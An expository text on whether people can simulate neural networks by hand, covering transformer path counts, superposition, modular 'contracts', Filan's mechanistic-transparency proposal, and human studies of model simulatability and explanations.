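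A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13^12 paths, or about 23.3 trillion. One path bypasses every head, 144 go through a single head and 9,504 go through two. More than three-quarters go through 11 or 12 heads.

Most of the long paths may matter little. Dong and colleagues proved that stacking attention layers without a residual stream or MLPs rapidly makes the vectors at all positions identical, under a condition on the size of the weights. They infer that networks with a residual stream rely heavily on short paths, and their experiments support this. Elhage and colleagues found that paths through two heads had only a small effect in their two-layer model. If this holds for larger models, a reader could ignore most of the 23 trillion paths with little loss.

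The count is too low in another respect. The expansion holds the attention weights fixed, so it omits every route through the queries and keys that determine them, including the route that makes an induction head work. It also doesn't work for models with MLPs, because replacing negative numbers with zero is not a linear operation. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

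### The labour of a hand calculation

Running the model doesn't require following each path separately. Each layer adds up its inputs and passes on a single sum, just as a person can work out 13^12 with a few multiplications instead of writing out 23 trillion terms. The work of calculating by hand depends on the number of parameters, while the number of paths measures how long an account listing every path would be.

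GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, and each requires about one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about 248 million operations. A person doing one operation per second without sleep would need roughly eight years to work through one token. At ten seconds per multiplication and 2,000 working hours a year, the pace behind the figure of nearly 4,000 years for Pythia 2.8B, it would take about 170 years. These times for GPT-2 Small are rough estimates, not published measurements. They leave out the work of comparing queries with keys and mixing the values, which grows with the length of the text and adds about 15 per cent at 1,000 tokens.

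A computer does all this in a fraction of a second and can save the results. Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, a software library for storing or replacing the values inside a model as it runs. For GPT-2 Small, a log of the heads' queries, keys, values and outputs, the MLPs' neurons and outputs, and the final scores would contain about 140,000 numbers per token. At one number per second, a person could read the log for one token in about 40 hours, or a work week, instead of eight years.

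### Why a complete trace can explain so little

After that week, the reader would still have little idea why the model produced the word it did. The 0.78 in the toy transformer has no name or unit, unlike the 6 in the shop's trace, which is named postage and measured in pounds.

There may be no name to find for a number in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that someone could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. For example, a quarter turn changes the toy model's final vector from (3.41, 1.85) to (−1.85, 3.41). If the vectors for "the" and "of" turn with it, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), their scores are still 3.41 and 1.85. Every number in the log entry for the final vector has changed place or sign, but the prediction is the same. Rotating the neurons inside an MLP doesn't preserve behaviour in this way, because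 the MLP sets each neuron's value to zero if it is negative, and a rotation would change which values are negative.

*Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, a forum post, compares programs that people wrote in an unknown language with programs made of random machine code that happens to work. A reader who worked out the language could read every program written in it, but would have to start almost from scratch with each machine-code program. The post argues that the specialised parts of a network must exchange information in consistent formats, which a reader could learn once and use throughout the model.

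Franco and colleagues provide some evidence on whether such messages are readable. They had a language model write a short description of each signal that ACC++ found, then tested whether a judge, also a language model, matched the description to texts with a strong signal more often than to random texts. The descriptions passed for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The test is lenient, since even a vague description can be enough to tell texts with a strong signal from random ones.

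Naming the parts of a computation is not enough to make it easy to follow either. In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues could express each head's effect as a table whose rows and columns are tokens. They could look up individual entries and explain some odd errors. For example, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also do the same for "keep … in bay", because it cannot treat the three words as a unit. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. They called the result a "giant pile of cards", because they understood the algorithm but the tables were far too large for anyone to hold in mind.

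Larger models have a further problem called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a stream of two numbers has to record whether a token is French, whether it is a verb and whether it belongs to a name. Training could give these three facts directions 120 degrees apart, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only one fact is true, later layers can distinguish them. But a reader who sees only the −0.5 in the first slot cannot tell whether the token is a verb or part of a name, and if all three facts are true, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), as if none were. The arrangement works well enough if the facts are rarely true together.

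The residual stream is under great pressure to store information this way. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding MLPs have about 100 times as many neurons in total as the stream has dimensions. Individual neurons also often respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads do too, and conclude that neurons, heads and layers are not the natural units of a network. Barez and colleagues cite more encouraging recent evidence that MLP neurons are easier to interpret than the stream, which fits Cammarata's hypothesis that most neurons are understandable. Some tools instead trace a more readable replacement for the model, which may work differently from the original.

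Even when every value has a label, the answer may depend on many of them. In GPT-2 Small, the score of each candidate word is the sum of 157 contributions, from the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Suppose the top word scores 2 points higher than the runner-up, and 150 of the contributions each add 0.02 to that difference. Together they add 3 points, so the other seven must subtract 1. A reader who dismissed every contribution smaller than 0.05 in size as noise would predict the wrong word.

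A model may also have several routes to the same answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues used an automated search to find the edges that five Pythia models need for a simple copying task, in which the model is given "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". They ran 75 searches, varying only how common the tokens were. The searches returned different sets of edges, even when repeated with equally common tokens. Yet edges found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and a core shared by most of the sets achieved at least 99 per cent of their performance in every model but the smallest. The researchers conclude that the models have redundant routes and that the search picks among them somewhat arbitrarily. A person who traces one route correctly may therefore be wrong to think that the model depends on it.

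They also compared two ways of testing a set of edges. One kept only the edges the search had selected. The other kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, and measured accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher. So a reader can have the right list of components and still be missing most of the connections that produce the answer.

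## Why high-level functions make a computation easier to follow

Programmers routinely follow commercial software, even though it can produce logs far longer than GPT-2 Small's 140,000 numbers per token. They can ignore most of the values because other programmers have divided the software into functions, and a reader can use a function without looking inside it.

### What a contract saves

Suppose the shop replaces its postage line with a twenty-line function. The function converts the parcel's weight to grams, finds a price band, checks whether the postcode is on an island, applies any discount and rounds the result. Its contract, the statement of what it returns for which inputs, is much shorter. Given the value of the goods, the weight and the postcode, it returns the charge in the shop's printed price list.

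A customer who knows the function's contract can look up the charge and skip the twenty lines, without writing down the weight in grams or the price band. If those lines were part of the main program, the customer would have to keep both values in case a later line used them. Because the function returns only the charge, no later line can depend on the other values, as long as the function doesn't also change something outside itself, such as the price of the goods.

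The customer also uses a different method than the function to find the charge. Similarly, a person can alphabetize five names by eye, while a program may compare them two at a time. Someone who relies on contracts simulates the program at the level at which its author wrote it, and assumes the steps inside its functions work without following them.

Simulatability depends on which functions the reader may treat as primitives, or single steps. If "run the transformer" counted as a primitive, anyone could simulate any transformer in one step, and simulatability would no longer distinguish one transformer from another. A function should count as a primitive only if the reader can produce its result from memory, by hand or by looking it up.

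Tenenberg, in *Virtual machines and program comprehension*, applied this idea to a program that visits every point in a network by following its links. The full program would take several thousand lines of C++, but its top level has only about fifty. Those lines use a "graph" to store the network and a "stack" to keep track of the points still to visit. Anyone who knows that a stack returns the item added last can follow them without knowing how the computer stores the stack. Tenenberg argued that the effort of simulating a program depends on the size of the level a person is simulating, not on the size of the whole program. He was replying to some psychologists who had studied programmers and concluded that people could not simulate large programs in their heads.

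Tenenberg argues that a reader can learn what a function does without seeing its inner code, just as almost everyone learns the basic operations of a programming language without reading the machine code behind them. People learn those operations from descriptions, examples and familiar names, and they can learn what a stack does in the same ways, although familiar names sometimes mislead them. Tenenberg offered these claims as hypotheses and supported them with examples, not with a new experiment. The claims also concern the length of a program more than the length of its run. On a network with a million points, a reader of the fifty-line program would still have to go through its main loop about a million times.

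### Copying a string with two functions

A program that copies a string of letters shows how much the choice of primitives can save. The string contains no letter twice. It stands between two slashes, and the second slash is the signal to start copying. The program writes one symbol at a time with two functions:

```
note(i) = the symbol just before position i
next    = the symbol at the position whose note equals the current symbol
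```

The current symbol is always the last one in the text. For the string "k d m", the text and its notes look like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | / | k | d | m | / |
| Note | none | / | k | d | m |

The current symbol is the second slash. The note at position 2 is also a slash, so the program writes the symbol there, which is k. Now k is the current symbol, and the note at position 3 is k, so the program writes d. The note at position 4 is d, so the program writes m. The note at position 5 is m, so the program writes a slash, which marks the end of the copy.

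A reader who checks the notes from left to right finds the four matches after one, two, three and four comparisons, or ten in total. Filling in the four notes brings the total to 14 steps. At ten seconds per step, the whole copy takes 140 seconds.

The two functions do the same jobs as the two attention heads that continued "Aunt" with "Sally", and researchers have recovered a copying program of this kind automatically from a trained transformer. Following such a transformer number by number is another matter. Take a standard one with two layers and a residual stream 64 numbers wide. Each attention layer has four matrices of 64 by 64 parameters, for the queries, keys, values and output. Each MLP has 256 neurons and two matrices of 64 by 256. The work per token is:

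```
attention, one layer:   4 × 64 × 64     =  16,384 parameters
MLP, one layer:         2 × 64 × 256    =  32,768 parameters
two layers:             2 × 49,152      =  98,304 parameters
operations:             2 × 98,304      = 196,608
```

As in the estimate for GPT-2 Small, each parameter requires two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The total is about 197,000 operations per token, leaving out smaller calculations such as scoring the possible next tokens. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need 273 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to process one token. The transformer has to process eight tokens to write k, d, m and the final slash, which would take a person slightly more than a working year.

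This comparison is a little unfair to the transformer because copying doesn't require MLPs, and without them the count falls to about 65,500 operations per token. Most of the remaining gap comes from the difference in basic operations. A person can see at a glance whether two letters are the same. The transformer represents each letter as 64 numbers, and computing the queries at one position in one layer takes 4,096 multiplications before the comparison starts. A reader who had to match letters this way would lose most of the benefit of the two-function program.

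### How many values people can hold

In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) studied how people keep track of a program's values when they trace it in their heads. They ran four experiments, each with 15 people recruited online who had passed a short Python programming test. Participants were not allowed to use pen and paper.

In the first experiment, 15 participants saw ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each, then had to give the value of every variable. They recalled 6.5 values on average when the variable names were single letters and 7.2 when the names were common nouns, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recall varied widely between participants, and five of them averaged nine or more with both kinds of name.

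The second experiment added arithmetic. Each line defined a new variable from earlier ones, and the line disappeared once the participant had worked out the variable's value. On average, participants got as far as the eighth of 11 lines, which the researchers count as remembering about six variables. That number was not significantly lower than in the first experiment.

Many of the mistakes looked like swaps, in which a person uses one variable in place of another. For example, if x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, someone who answers 7 when asked for b − x has probably used t instead of x. Of 101 wrong answers, 53 fitted a swap, and the researchers classed the other 48 as calculation errors. Half the swaps came at line 7 or later, whereas the typical calculation error came at line 3 or 4. Swaps would be expected to come later if memory was filling up, but the pattern may be partly an effect of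 the method, because a swap can explain more of the possible wrong answers when there are more variables.

In the third experiment, the whole program was on screen, but each line was blurred until participants moved the mouse over it. Their mouse movements revealed two ways of reading. In the shop's program, a line-by-line reader would start with the goods and work down to the total. An on-demand reader would start with the total, see that it needs the subtotal and the tax, go up to find the subtotal, and continue in this way while remembering what each value was for. Participants read on demand in 55 per cent of trials and line by line in 45 per cent, and most of them largely stuck to one method. On-demand readers went back to each line 1.37 more times on average, which the researchers interpret as a sign of forgetting.

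In the last experiment, the researchers put each addition or subtraction into its own function and showed participants one function at a time. The two ways of reading no longer differed significantly in how often people went back. The researchers suggest that the functions made line-by-line reading harder because participants had to work out the order of the steps themselves.

The memory results support dividing a program into functions. Few people can reliably remember ten intermediate values, so a function that reduces them to one removes many chances to forget or swap a value. The experiment with functions does not support this. Its functions had arbitrary names and did one operation each, so they hid almost no detail, and participants had to go to each function's definition to find out what it did. The researchers also did not directly compare how accurately or quickly people traced code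 with and without functions.

Crichton and colleagues acknowledge that working with pen and paper is different from working from memory. Paper removes most of the risk of forgetting, but the reader still has to write values down and find them again, and shorter notes make that easier too.

### What a good division requires

Functions can also make a program harder to follow. Crichton and colleagues give the example of a function *f*(x, r, q) that returns r − q + x. The program around it has its own variable q, which it passes to the function as x. A reader has to remember that q means one thing outside the function and another inside it, even though the function replaces only one subtraction and one addition.

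A function saves work only if its contract is true. The copying program works only if all the letters are different. In "k d k m", both d and m have the note k. A reader who always takes the first match will write k, d, k, d forever. An attention head doing the same job would probably divide its attention between d and m. Someone who knew only that the program "copies the string" would predict neither result, so the contract must include the condition that no letter repeats. For a trained network, checking that a part does what its name describes is itself difficult.

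The function should also have few inputs and outputs. In the copying program, only one letter per position passes from the first function to the second. If we instead divided the small transformer into two functions, one for each layer, 64 numbers per position would pass between them. The eight tokens of the copying task would then require 512 numbers instead of eight letters. Each layer's contract would be exact but no easier to use than the matrices themselves.

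A part also needs a description that a person can apply. A reader can fill in every note from "the preceding letter". "The weighted sum of neurons 12, 40 and 197" may be just as accurate, but the reader still has to do the calculation.

Finally, the parts should interact as little as possible. Among 20 parts, there are 190 pairs that might affect each other. If the parts form four groups of five, and each group affects the others only as a unit, a reader has to consider 40 pairs of parts within the groups and six pairs of groups.

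Trained networks often fail to meet this condition. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as the one in which John gives a bottle to Mary. They replaced one attention head's activity with its activity on a similar sentence in which no name was repeated, and measured the change in the right name's lead over the wrong one in score. For a head that copies the right name to the output, the lead fell by only 0.29 points. When they did the reverse, putting the head's normal activity into a run on the similar sentence, the lead rose by 2.58 points, almost nine times as much. To know how much this head contributes, a reader therefore has to know what the rest of the network is doing.

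The effect of a group of heads can even change direction when other heads are disabled. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as responsible for this task. While those 26 work normally, the other 118 add 1.44 points to the right name's lead. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled the 26, the other heads reduced the lead by 1.08 points. A contract that said the 118 heads "help to find the right name" would therefore become false when the 26 were disabled.

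The same team found far less interaction in transformers that software had built from written programs. Interaction was practically zero for every part and every pair of inputs in 99 of 129 such programs. The software keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. The amount of interaction also depends on the test. In ordinary language models, interaction was much smaller when the two sentences were nearly the same.

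### Small errors in many parts

A contract for part of a trained network will often be only approximately true. Suppose a description of a network uses 20 functions, each of which gives the right result 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the output, the description will be right about 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). With 100 functions, this falls to about 37 per cent. For a description with 20 functions to be right 99 per cent of the time, each function would need to be right about 99.95 per cent of the time.

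The errors may not be independent. If all 20 functions fail on the same one per cent of inputs, the description is right 99 per cent of the time, but if no two fail together, it is right only 80 per cent of the time. The higher figure is not always better for the reader, because that one per cent may be the unusual inputs the reader most wants to understand.

Readers make mistakes, which is a reason to prefer a shorter description. Someone who makes a mistake once in 10,000 operations has about three chances in a billion of doing the small transformer's 197,000 operations without one, although many mistakes would be too small to change the output. The same person would complete the 14 steps of the copying program without a mistake 99.9 per cent of the time. High-level functions greatly reduce the number of steps in which the reader can go wrong, but they may describe the network less exactly.

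### A network as pseudocode

Programmers can design software around clear contracts, but anyone who wants clear contracts for a trained network has to find its functions after training. Daniel Filan proposed this in a forum post, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley announced in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). He wanted tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an informal program for human readers, from which developers could understand the network's algorithm without running the network. He called this mechanistic transparency.

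The pseudocode could use high-level functions such as "sort" or "detect cats". Each would have its own pseudocode, made of smaller functions, down to pieces of the network that a reader could understand with pen and paper within an hour. Putting the pieces back together should give the original network, or one so close that the differences don't matter. If the reconstructed network does differ slightly, Filan thought developers should probably deploy it instead of the original, since it is the one they would have explained exactly.

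Filan also ruled out divisions that don't help a reader understand the network. For example, it would be useless to describe a 256-layer image classifier as *f*₂(*f*₁(input)), where *f*₁ is the first 128 layers and *f*₂ is the rest. A useful description might be that the network combines edges into shapes such as floppy ears, then uses those shapes to decide what the picture shows. If the network applies the same function in many places, the pseudocode should define it once.

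The proposal is close to Barnett's blank-paper test. In the comments on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, Filan endorsed Barnett's account as a description of mechanistic transparency. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, researchers in the broader field have since adopted the similar aim of specifying a network's computation completely, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

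Wei Dai, a cryptographer and programmer, doubted that the resulting pseudocode would be readable. Programmers often find it easier to write new code than to understand someone else's. Dai had once rewritten a piece of data-compression software because Dai could not track down a bug, and the new version was easier to understand but significantly slower. Training that rewards only performance would not favor the slower, clearer version. Dai guessed that a network with human-level abilities would turn into so many modules and interactions that no team of people could understand it. The pseudocode would be "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", where the superintelligence is the training process. Training for understandability as well would be much harder, perhaps impossible, partly because it is expensive to have people judge how understandable a network is.

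Filan replied that people might not have to judge it. Training can penalize some simple quantity, and the right penalty might make networks easier to understand as a side effect. Dai had suggested training small modules separately and using the method only on the ones most important for safety, but Filan was more ambitious. Small modules with concrete tasks might be hard to combine into a capable system, and large ones might be as hard to understand as an ordinary network. In later research, Filan therefore looked for ways to make a single network more modular during training.

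*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) measures how well a network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between them. One test used small networks that recognise handwritten digits, some trained with a penalty that encourages such groups and some pruned by removing most of their connections. The table gives averages for ten networks of each kind. The middle column is the paper's measure divided by the number of groups, 12, which is roughly the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it.

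| Training | Connection strength leading outside the group | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 95.7% |
| With the penalty | 74% | 95.9% |
| With pruning | 59% | 93.4% |
| With both | 46% | 89.6% |

The penalty works, at least in small networks, and by itself it does not reduce accuracy. But even in the most modular networks, almost half of the connection strength runs between groups, and in pruned networks the penalty raises the error rate from 6.6 to 10.4 per cent. Another method, which starts training from weights already arranged in groups, did not reduce accuracy, but it worked much less well in convolutional networks, a type commonly used for images.

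Ordinary training also produces some modularity. Filan and colleagues found that large image classifiers were more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 versions with their weights shuffled. In another experiment, small networks received two digits side by side. Networks that had to add the digits could process each half separately, and they were more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions than networks that received the same digit twice. But *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper on the same measure, calls trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

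A more basic limitation is that the measure uses only weights. A group of neurons with few outside connections has a narrow boundary, but it may still do something that nobody can name. Filan's reply to Dai requires both a narrow boundary and a function that someone can name.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives a reason to expect a less tangled computation than Dai did. Suppose the same MLP stores the city where the Eiffel Tower stands and also helps to do arithmetic with months. If the two jobs interfered with each other, the network would make mistakes, so training should keep them apart. Parts that do related jobs, such as closing different kinds of brackets, may still interact heavily, and parts that are active on almost every input probably interact with nearly everything. But several small groups of interacting parts would be much easier to analyse than one large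 group. The argument is mainly theoretical, supported by the observation that many parts of the model seem to specialise in very different contexts. The heads in GPT-2 Small interact strongly even within a single narrow task, which is a reason for caution.

Researchers have continued to look for penalties that produce modules. Some researchers assign the neurons positions in space and penalise long connections, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this method to networks that learn by trial and error. In 2026, Sawant and Krejčí still listed modularity during training as a direction for future work, as long as it does not substantially harm the models' abilities.

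Filan also addressed contracts that are only roughly true. Once developers have a description of what a module should do, they can train the module further to fit it better. Filan hoped that if they did this separately for each module, any remaining errors would be independent and would make the system somewhat worse instead of causing a disaster. One critic suspected that contracts for these modules are imperfect because no perfect ones exist, in which case further training would not help much.

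The same critic compared a trained network to a laptop that falls from the sky before anyone has built one. Engineers understand real laptops because they built them from parts they already understood, but nobody has built a network that way when training produced it all at once. Filan still found the comparison with real laptops useful, because no single engineer has to understand every component as long as someone understands each subsystem and how the subsystems work together. The critic then suggested a compromise in which developers train a moderately capable network as a whole, work out what its modules do, and use those modules to build a more capable one.

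## Measuring simulatability with readers and with counts

Researchers measure simulatability in two main ways. They can give people a model and check whether they reach the same output, or they can count something about the model, such as its operations or length, and assume that a higher count means more work for a reader. Experiments with people are slow and expensive, but researchers need them to learn which counts reflect how hard a model is to follow.

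### Running small models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people, recruited online, to work through three small models each. The models were a decision tree drawn as a flow chart, a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability) and a neural network. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet listing which numbers to multiply, add and compare, so they needed only school arithmetic.

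For each model, participants first worked out whether its output for a given input was yes or no. They then worked out the new output after one input value changed slightly. Slack and colleagues had in mind a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer may want to check that the score is correct and to argue that a small change in the facts would alter it.

The models had two, three or five inputs with no real-world meaning, so nobody could rely on outside knowledge. Half of the correct answers were yes, and half of the small changes altered the output, so guessing would give 50 per cent on either question. The table gives the number of correct answers from the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best.

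| Model | Given input | After a small change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Slack and colleagues conclude that all three models are simulatable, because people did significantly better than chance on the given input. This is a much weaker standard than Lipton's, which requires a person to reach the model's output. If everyone who could not work out the answer guessed, the network's score of 60 per cent would mean that about 20 per cent of people worked out its output and half of the other 80 per cent guessed correctly. The same calculation gives 27 per cent for the regression and 54 per cent for the tree. These are rough estimates, since someone who makes a small arithmetic error may still get the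 right yes or no.

People did significantly better with trees than with the other two models on both questions. The gap between the regression and the network on the given input could be due to chance, perhaps because their worksheets were so similar. After a small change to the input, the network was the only model on which people did not do significantly better than guessing.

People also took noticeably longer to run the network than the other models, in some cases more than 30 minutes. Because of pilot tests, the researchers had dropped a planned set of models with ten inputs. For all three models, people spent much less time on the changed input than on the original one, which suggests that they did not run the whole model again.

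### Why a small change is harder to follow in a network

One of the network worksheets shows how a person can do all the arithmetic and still not know how a change would affect the answer. Its inputs are a = −85 and b = −17. The first three neurons return 206.54, 16.42 and 0. Each of the next three neurons computes a weighted sum of these numbers and adds a constant. The totals are −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06, all negative, so all three neurons return zero. The result of the last step is therefore just its constant, −4.78, which gives the answer "no".

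Now a changes to −89. The first two neurons return 216.22 and 17.26, and the third still returns 0. In the next group, the total of −0.83 stays the same because its weights are zero, and the other two totals fall further below zero. All three neurons still return zero, so the final number is exactly −4.78 again.

A reader who noticed that these neurons were far from switching on could have answered in seconds. But someone can fill in every blank on the worksheet correctly without noticing this or considering which numbers matter, because each blank requires only one product or sum.

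The effect of a change is easier to find in a tree or a regression than in a network. In a tree, the reader only has to check whether the new value changes an answer on the path. In a regression, the total changes by the change in the input multiplied by one weight. In a network, the change can spread to every neuron, and any of them may switch on or off.

The experiment's design probably made the difference larger. For the changed input, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no new blanks to fill in. They could easily follow a flow chart again by eye, but anyone rerunning the network had to set out the whole calculation themselves.

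### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also tested whether the runtime operation count, the number of elementary operations a model performs on one input, predicts how well people do. They rewrote each model's prediction code in plain Python and counted its arithmetic and true-or-false operations. Each question in a tree takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the current node is a leaf, and comparing. Reaching the leaf takes two more, so a path with five questions takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32.

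The operation count is a slightly odd measure of human work, because it includes checking whether a box is a leaf, which a person sees at a glance on a flow chart. Still, people generally took longer on models with more operations. Their accuracy fell clearly for trees as the count rose, but not for the other two models.

Participants consistently failed on the largest networks. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, but they note that only networks were that large, so the cause could be the number of operations or something else about networks. Researchers could separate the two by testing people on a tree with a path of 33 questions, which takes 101 operations, and on a network with the same count. If the limit is near 100 operations, the small copying transformer takes nearly 2,000 times that many, at about 197,000 per token.

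### Seeing the formula can make prediction worse

A worksheet makes people do every step. Without one, people who have everything they need to simulate a model may not bother. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, who used a model to estimate the prices of flats in New York. The simplest version of the model was:

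price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a 925-square-foot flat with one bathroom, this gives $1,015,000. Some participants saw this formula, and some saw a version with eight features. Others saw only that the model used two or eight features. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any differences came from how the researchers presented the model.

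In the first two experiments, participants saw ten flats with the model's predictions, then guessed what it would predict for new flats. People with the two-feature formula made the smallest errors, while those with the eight-feature formula made the largest, larger even than the errors of people with no formula. The researchers had not predicted this last result, but it appeared in both experiments.

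The eight-feature formula is simulatable by Lipton's definition, since anyone with a calculator could work it out in a few minutes. The experiments instead measured what people do for a flat $2.50 when a rough guess is acceptable. A bank that publishes a simulatable formula can't assume that its customers will do the calculation.

Being able to predict the model also did not help people notice its mistakes. One test flat had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it prices this flat at $1,516,000. In the first two experiments, people who had seen a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who had not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated the prices themselves before seeing the model.

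The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the flat's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a warning about it. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula again did worse than those who didn't. Among participants who got the warning, there was no significant difference. The researchers themselves had used the formula to work out which flats the model would overprice, so it was useful for finding faults, though not for people who were busy estimating prices.

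### Which kinds of complexity cost time

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the form of a model in more detail. Participants read short lists of rules about which foods or medicines suited an imaginary alien, for example, that an alien who is grumpy in rainy weather should have dairy or vegetables. They had to recommend a food or medicine, check a recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong. The team recruited 900 people but analysed only the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long over an answer, so the results describe people who could already do the task.

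Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time for a correct answer, and each extra concept added about six seconds. A concept here is a combination of conditions, such as "rainy and grumpy", that appears in several rules. Repeating single conditions more often had no significant effect. More complicated rules did not significantly reduce accuracy either, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. Questions about changed facts were harder, as in the experiment by Slack and colleagues. They took 9 to 21 seconds longer than making a recommendation, and people got more of them wrong.

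Some lists named each concept on a separate line and then used the name in the rules, while others spelled out the whole combination every time. The most surprising result was that names slowed people down by 8 to 13 seconds, when the researchers had expected them to help.

This result is weaker evidence against high-level functions than it seems, because the names in this experiment had few of the advantages of a good function. Each name appeared only twice after its definition, and participants had to work out every concept to answer the question, so naming a concept only gave them another line to find. By contrast, a programmer already knows what "sort" returns and may see it dozens of times. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether familiar concepts would give a different result.

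### Predicting a model from its explanations

Nobody can run a large network by hand in a reasonable time, so most experiments on such models use forward simulation, usually with explanations to help the predictor. Poché and colleagues report that DARPA, the US military's research agency, defined simulatability in this predictive sense in its explainable AI programme.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed tests to isolate the effect of explanations, which they say no earlier study had done. They collected more than 2,100 responses on models for text and tables. Besides forward simulation, they used counterfactual simulation, in which people saw an input, its output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of that input. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them with altered inputs, so asking readers whether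 they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing them.

People can also score highly by knowing the task instead of the model. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, built language models that explain a decision by pointing to similar training examples. Workers matched 90 per cent of the model's decisions about whether film reviews were positive when shown these examples, and 42 per cent when shown randomly chosen ones. But the best of these models classify about 97 per cent of the reviews correctly, so a person who ignored the explanations and judged every review correctly would match the model about 97 per cent of the time. The random examples seem to have misled people, which makes the real explanations look more informative than they were.

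Cases where the model is wrong are more revealing. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, counts a prediction as successful if it matches the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong. A participant who names the right bird can therefore fail, and one who doesn't know the bird can succeed by anticipating the classifier's mistake.

Explanations can also leak the answer. If the explanation for a model's rating of a review is that the critic loved the ending, a reader can predict "positive" without learning anything about how the model works. One precaution is to hide the model's output, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does in a preregistered experiment with 20 test questions per person. This prevents direct copying, but the wording of an explanation can still give the answer away.

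A stricter control separates explanations that leak the output from those that don't. An explanation leaks if someone who sees only the explanation can guess the output. Researchers measure how much the explanations improve predictions in each group, then average the two results so that a large number of leaky explanations cannot dominate. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and improve predictions by 40 percentage points, while the other 20 improve them by 2 points. The overall improvement is 32.4 points and the average of the two groups is 21, but the 2-point improvement from explanations that don't leak is probably the most informative figure.

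Counterfactual simulation is another solution. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a text, a question about it and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a different question about the same text. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. Because the predictor knows the original answer both times, an explanation that only reveals that answer doesn't improve the prediction. To help, the explanation must contain information about the model that also applies to the new question.

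### Models as readers

Many recent studies replace the human predictor with another model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to imitate a target with the help of explanations and another without them, then measures the value of the explanations by the difference in accuracy. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) applies a similar idea to translation. The method costs little to run and lets researchers compare many kinds of explanation on the same test, but a model may benefit from patterns that no person would notice.

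Language models that have already learned the task pose a further problem because they can often predict a classifier's answers without any explanation, as Poché and colleagues found. Comparing results with and without explanations removes some of this effect, but leaves less room for good explanations to improve predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* makes this comparison with both people and language models, so researchers can at least check whether the two agree.

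Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, describe an earlier proposal to ask a language model to explain a program and use its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, to score how hard the program is to interpret. They rejected this method for their own work because it would be too slow for large experiments. Another weakness is that a program may be easy for a language model but far too long for a person.

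### Predicting the steps as well as the output

Almost all of these tests score only the output. Saha, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Summarization Programs*, instead asked people to predict a model's steps. Their model summarises a news article by writing a small program, which software then runs to produce the summary. Each step of the program shortens a sentence, rephrases it, or merges two sentences into one.

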